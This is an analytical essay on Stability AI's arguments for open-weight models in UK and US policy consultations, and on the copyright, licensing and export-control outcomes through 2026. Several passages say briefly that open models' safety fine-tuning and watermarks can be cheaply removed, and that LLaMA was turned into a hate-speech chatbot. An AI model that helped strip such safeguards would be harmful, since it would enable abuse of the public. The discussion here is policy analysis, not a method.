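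On security, the committee's view was closer to Hogarth's. It noted that after Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto the forum 4chan, users reportedly took less than two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech. Google DeepMind told the committee that anyone can get round the safeguards of an openly available model. The committee thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, but it asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, and to review whether it was safe for developers to publish the weights, code and training data of some types of model.

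It also called for mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with legal powers to suspend a release, recall a model or order a website to take it down. It said the tests should not create undue barriers for open developers. The power to suspend a release matters most for open models, because a takedown order can stop a site such as Hugging Face from offering the weights but doesn't affect copies that people already have. The proposal would turn what Brooks had qualified with "perhaps" into a legal power to block a release.

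### The government's answer

Michelle Donelan (2024), the science secretary, replied in April. She agreed that open-source AI would have an important role in competition and innovation, and promised that any rules for highly capable models would be targeted to avoid or minimise harm to valuable open-source work. The government expected that it would eventually need binding rules for developers of the most powerful systems, but thought it was too early to legislate.

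Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wrote back asking for more on competition and copyright. Donelan (2024) replied in a second letter on 16 May that promoting competition and innovation was already a core objective of the government's digital regulation plan, and that a bill then before Parliament would give the CMA new powers. The government therefore agreed with Brooks's first request but made no new policy in response. Donelan also repeated a commitment to promote open-source AI "where it is safe to do so".

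The government's early findings on liability were awkward for Stability, which wanted duties to fall mainly on the companies that deploy models. In her April response, Donelan warned that these companies might be "on the hook" for risks that arose during training and that they could neither understand nor fix. Existing law made it hard to hold developers to account for some of those risks. The government suspected that this was discouraging AI adoption by businesses, which Brooks hoped open models would encourage.

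Stability's case did better on which models the government itself should use. The committee had suggested exploring a "sovereign" language model, built to order and run on secure government machines, and considered an off-the-shelf model too risky. At the September hearing, Hogarth had wondered whether it was worth spending $100 million on a new model when the state could adapt an older open one. The government decided against a sovereign model for the time being and said it was working to improve open models for its own use, the kind of in-house adaptation Brooks had argued for.

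Labour came to power in July 2024 and promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. In the Lords debate on the committee's report that November, the Labour peer Lord Knight repeated Brooks's line about search engines, social media and cloud companies (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The government had not introduced its promised bill by the end of 2025, so Britain still had no general requirement to get a licence or pass a test before publishing model weights.

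### Copyright and the Getty case

Brooks told the Lords twice that a language model does not store its training data. He said it learns to read and write, and applies that knowledge to new material. He admitted that a model can sometimes recall information that was overrepresented in the dataset, but called this "an ancillary artefact" of training. Whether a model stores its training data matters a lot to an open developer, because if the weights contained copies of protected works, the developer would distribute those copies with every download.

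He also defended training on public data without permission. He argued that large, varied datasets made models less biased, and he believed US law protected such training as fair use. Stability had received about 165 million requests to leave works out of training and was honouring them in its next models. Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, objected that copyright requires permission in advance. Publishers' Licensing Services pointed out that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has already been trained on. Open weights add to the difficulty because copies of the model are already in circulation.

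The committee sided with the rights holders. It thought it unfair for technology companies to profit from protected works without permission or payment, and told the government to set out how it would settle the dispute if talks between AI companies and rights holders had not succeeded by spring 2024. The talks failed. UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* quotes Stowell calling the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". Brooks had also complained about the lack of clarity, but he wanted the government to resolve it in favour of AI companies.

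Getty had meanwhile sued Stability in the High Court. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that Stable Diffusion was trained in the UK. It kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies that someone else made. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty argued that the model's weights were infringing copies because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

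Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. Getty had to show that Stable Diffusion was both an "article" and an "infringing copy". According to a case summary by the law firm CMS, she accepted that an AI model could in principle be an article, even though it is not a physical object. But she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

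This strongly supports what Brooks had told the Lords, at least for image models. His qualification about overrepresented material also held up. Getty won a narrow part of its trade mark claim because some versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with iStock or Getty watermarks, which appear on a very large number of stock photographs. Language models may be different. A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this amounted to copying.

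Brooks had warned that Britain would lose out if developers moved abroad. In this case, however, training outside the UK gave Stability a legal advantage, because it helped to keep the central question, whether training itself infringes copyright, out of an English court. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had told the committee in 2023 that anyone who intended to infringe copyright could easily train a model in another country.

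In December 2025 the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal. She said in her ruling that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the original. On that reading, Stability could lose even if Brooks is right about how models work.

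## The March 2024 response to the US request for comment on open weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. One section required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to send the president recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises on telecoms and internet policy, handled the work. In February 2024 it published its questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* and allowed 30 days for answers.

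The order called these models "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. NTIA asked how the risks of publishing the weights compare with those of closed models and ordinary software, how soon open models match closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after publication. It also asked whether training compute, for which the order had set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, was a useful measure of risk.

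Stability's own base models were too small to qualify as dual-use foundation models, but the company responded because it feared that rules for the largest models would lead to licensing. Its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* reported "significant anxiety" among open developers about that prospect.

### How much people build on open models

Stability counted the variants that outside developers had made from 18 families of open models, mostly by fine-tuning, and had shared on Hugging Face by February 2024. It found 78,493. The response lists ten families:

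| Base model family | Variants | Downloads of variants (millions) | Outside developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 44,395 | 237.6 | 11,577 |
| T5 (Google) | 13,547 | 7.5 | 3,648 |
| Llama (Meta) | 12,132 | 11.6 | 4,560 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) | 4,955 | 4.5 | 1,570 |
| SDXL (Stability AI) | 2,036 | 0.92 | 1,417 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 648 | 0.09 | 274 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 637 | 0.10 | 160 |
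| Falcon (TII, Abu Dhabi) | 615 | 0.30 | 355 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 512 | 0.04 | 282 |
| StableLM (Stability AI) | 258 | 0.02 | 128 |

The listed variants add up to 79,735, slightly more than the total for all 18 families, perhaps because Stability left SDXL, an image model, out of the total. BERT is a bigger problem because it accounts for over half of the listed variants and about nine-tenths of the downloads. Google released BERT in 2018 with at most 340 million parameters, and people mainly use it to classify and analyse text. The executive order covered only far larger models. The table is good evidence that thousands of people will build on a published model, but little evidence of what would be lost by restricting large models.

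Later figures support Stability better. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Brooks counted over 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Llama count is more than 11 times the 12,132 variants of early 2024, a large increase even if he counted differently.

### Four layers of protection

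Stability responded to concerns about misuse by citing the layers of defence Brooks had described in 2023: the model developer's work before release, the deployer's filters, the law, and detection by platforms. Deployers could also add watermarks to generated images, and a social network might review photorealistic images from new accounts unless trusted metadata confirmed their origin.

A developer's safeguards only partly survive once other people can retrain the weights. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) pointed out that users can reverse safety fine-tuning easily and cheaply, because it mostly teaches a model to refuse and leaves the underlying capability in place. Filtering the training data should last longer, since a user who wants the missing capability has to supply the missing data. That is easy for sexual images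 and much harder for specialist knowledge of cyberattacks. But Withers warned that hostile governments may have private datasets containing such knowledge.

Stability seems to have known that this protection was uncertain, because it asked the government to study how well models withstand malicious fine-tuning. Someone who runs a model at home avoids the deployer's filters and can delete the watermarking that Stability included in its open code by default. That leaves the law and the platforms, which work best against content that has to spread to do harm, such as a fake video of a candidate. They do much less about abuse images on a private computer or instructions for making a weapon.

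### The case against licensing

Several proposals would have required permission before a developer could train or release a model. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, to whom Stability had sent its paper in May 2023, later proposed licensing for models as capable as GPT-4. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, proposed licensing for any model scoring at least 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with criminal penalties for developers who went ahead without a licence. Stability estimated that this would have covered at least 250 existing open models. The example illustrates a problem with fixed test scores, because inexpensive models may reach the chosen score only a year after it distinguished advanced ones.

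Stability also argued that licensing would depart from normal US practice. Export controls generally do not apply to unclassified technology that is already public. The government had renegotiated international rules on "intrusion software" after security researchers and companies complained that the rules would obstruct legitimate work.

The company's constitutional argument was weaker. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued over export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court held that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. Stability quoted the panel's comparison with making mathematicians get a licence to publish equations. It did not mention that the appeals court withdrew the opinion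 later that year to rehear the case, and never issued a new one because the government relaxed the rules.

Weights are also less like speech than source code is. Programmers use code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections. In February 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that a company publishing designs for 3D-printed guns had not shown that its code was "expressive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Showing that weights are expressive would be hard, because they are billions of numbers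 produced by training.

Stability had a better case against compute thresholds, which it called "coarse proxies for risk". NTIA later gave the example of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. It also noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A size threshold can therefore miss a dangerous small model as well as catch a harmless large one. This supports testing what models can do, but not necessarily regulating less.

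Stability also warned about rules that don't mention open developers but would burden them, such as new liability for what other people do with a model. It wanted ordinary product liability to apply instead. This position is fair to someone who fine-tunes a model as a hobby, but less convincing for a large developer that could have foreseen a particular misuse and chose to publish anyway.

### When Stability would accept restrictions

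Stability proposed that policymakers go through four steps before intervening:

1. Assess the risk of catastrophic misuse, given what the model can realistically do.
2. Measure how far technical and legal safeguards reduce that risk.
3. Decide whether the remaining risk justifies intervention.
4. Weigh the cost of restrictions to transparency, competition and security.

For the third step, Stability suggested looking at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing technologies pose. It did not offer a threshold or say who would carry out the assessment or whether it had to happen before release. The timing matters because nobody can recall the weights after release.

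In the meantime, Stability asked for stronger laws against misuse, including one against distributing intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act made this a federal crime in May 2025. Stability also asked for public research into evaluating image, audio and video models as well as language models, for both everyday and catastrophic risks.

In paragraph 36, which goes further than the rest of the response, Stability argued that the difference between open and closed models matters little for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because "a single instance of theft or misuse could pose an unacceptable risk". It suggested that regulators might therefore focus on any weights without heightened security controls, including those of closed models that a company uses internally. Like the security guidelines that Stability had suggested to the Senate, such a rule would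 be incompatible with publishing the weights it covered. Yet in the next paragraph, Stability urged the government to regulate for safety "without limiting access to models".

### Marginal risk and weapons

Stability said there was little evidence that open models added much to weapons risk beyond what people could already find with a search engine. It quoted Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had called the weakness of the evidence on malicious use "striking".

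Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere made a more detailed case in Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). They had reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse. The studies persuaded them that open models added risk for child sexual abuse material, but not for the other six, which included biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Their own preliminary assessment also found a considerable added risk for non-consensual intimate images. Both problems involve image generators, so the best evidence of added risk concerned Stability's main product. Stability told NTIA that its models underpinned up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images. The researchers agreed with the company that the best places to intervene might be further downstream, for example on platforms.

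Withers accepted many of the benefits of open models, but his argument concerned more capable ones. He argued that America's adversaries would gain disproportionately from these, since a country with weaker models gains most from downloading stronger ones. Open weights could also help Chinese laboratories get round US controls on advanced chips by giving them models they could not train themselves. He suggested encouraging the spread of models near or slightly ahead of China's and discouraging the spread of the most advanced American ones.

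A reader can agree with both submissions, because the Stanford group was describing the evidence on existing models and Withers was asking what would happen if later models were more dangerous. They differ more on what to do while the evidence is poor. The Stanford group wanted substantial evidence before developers faced substantive requirements, while Withers gave more weight to release being irreversible.

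Stability's claim about weapons was reasonable in March 2024 but soon became dated. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill besides expertise, but comparing models with search engines is no longer enough to assess the risk.

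### How quickly open models catch up

In paragraphs 38 to 40, Stability told NTIA to assume that open models would soon match closed ones. It said the delay had fallen from about 28 months, between OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J, to about eight, between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This was thin evidence for a shrinking gap. The first comparison is odd because OpenAI had itself published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, well before GPT-J existed. GPT-4, a year old when Stability responded, still had no open equal.

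Withers thought the gap might widen. He expected training a leading model to cost over $1 billion within a few years, and leading companies had become more secretive about their methods and data. Mistral, a French company that had published its earlier flagship models, had just kept its new one closed.

So far, Stability's forecast has been more accurate. A 2026 article in Lawfare puts several Chinese open models at or near the frontier, which is slightly generous because the best of them are still some months behind the best closed models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, partly because of their low prices. But Withers was right that cost would be a problem. The developers that have kept up are mostly well-funded Chinese companies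 rather than the "everyday developers" in Stability's response.

If open models quickly match closed ones, they also quickly acquire their dangerous capabilities. Together with the disclosures of 2025, Stability's forecast implies that open models with similar biological expertise were likely within about a year, unless their developers took care to prevent it. Opponents of licensing can argue that restricting American developers would gain only a few months before someone else published an equivalent, but a government might badly need those months to prepare.

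### NTIA's conclusions

NTIA received 332 comments. Stability's position was common. Most of the organisations listed in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* favoured openness, including Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. Like Stability and the Stanford group, it based its analysis on marginal risk. It also found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with making weapons than information already on the internet.

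NTIA was more cautious about using marginal risk to justify releases. It said that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. Otherwise, each release would make the next one look less risky. It also noted that most research is done after models are released, so the evidence for restricting a model might come too late.

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA told the government to use closed models as an early warning by tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one. It said the government should also set warning thresholds for specific risks and decide which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. If the risks clearly outweighed the benefits, the government could restrict access or require licences. Stability got the outcome it wanted for existing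 models, but NTIA kept open the option that the company most wanted to rule out.

### US policy since 2024

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule placing export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted published weights under the same provision of export law that Stability had cited to NTIA. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical post on LessWrong, called the rule "largely symbolic" because of this and two other exemptions. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order later in January, and in May the department announced that it would not enforce the export rule.

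An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. It expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). They returned on 1 July. The developer of an open model could not have complied, because copies would already have been on other people's computers.

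In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open weights (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Like Stability, they argued that restrictions would weaken competition, and they added that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems.

The White House presented its testing framework to AI companies on 4 August and exempted American open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House is asking developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities, though an open model that made a big advance might face review later, Xinhua (2026) reported. Stability had worried that regulators would treat open models more harshly than closed ones,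 and the US government has done the opposite. The exemption makes little difference while American open models are well behind the frontier. If an open and a closed model were equally capable, it would make more sense to test the open one before release, because nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

By mid-October, the administration had not banned Chinese open models or put their developers on its trade blacklist, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

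### Brooks's later argument

By August 2025, OpenAI had published an open model less capable than its best closed one, and Meta had suggested that it might keep its most advanced models closed. In his AI Frontiers essay, Brooks objected to this emerging pattern, in which only the less capable models are open. He argued that everyone else would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". Governments should allow powerful open models by default, he wrote, and restrict one only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

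Brooks conceded more than Stability had in 2024. He accepted that closed access measurably lowers some risks at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that people can sometimes undo an open model's safeguards "with trivial ease". But he also wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That same summer, four leading companies reported expert-level biological knowledge in their models. NTIA's point about timing is a problem for his position too. If regulators must wait for strong evidence, and that evidence comes mainly from models that are already public, they will usually act too late.

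Brooks's best answer to this was to propose that governments could, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a government institute and document their reasons for releasing the model. This fits one reading of his 2023 evidence to the Lords, that tests would be compulsory but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. It is also compatible with Stability's opposition to licensing in March 2024, although the company asked NTIA only for research into evaluation and did not propose making it compulsory. However, unless the government could also delay a release, the developer could still publish the weights after an evaluation found the model dangerous.

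On a Lawfare podcast, Brooks warned that if the United States cut off the supply of open technology, China and others would provide it instead. Chinese models have since taken much of the market, although the United States has not banned publishing weights. A more likely cause, which Brooks had identified in his essay, is that frontier models are so expensive that perhaps only companies with another lucrative business will give them away, and perhaps only for a time.
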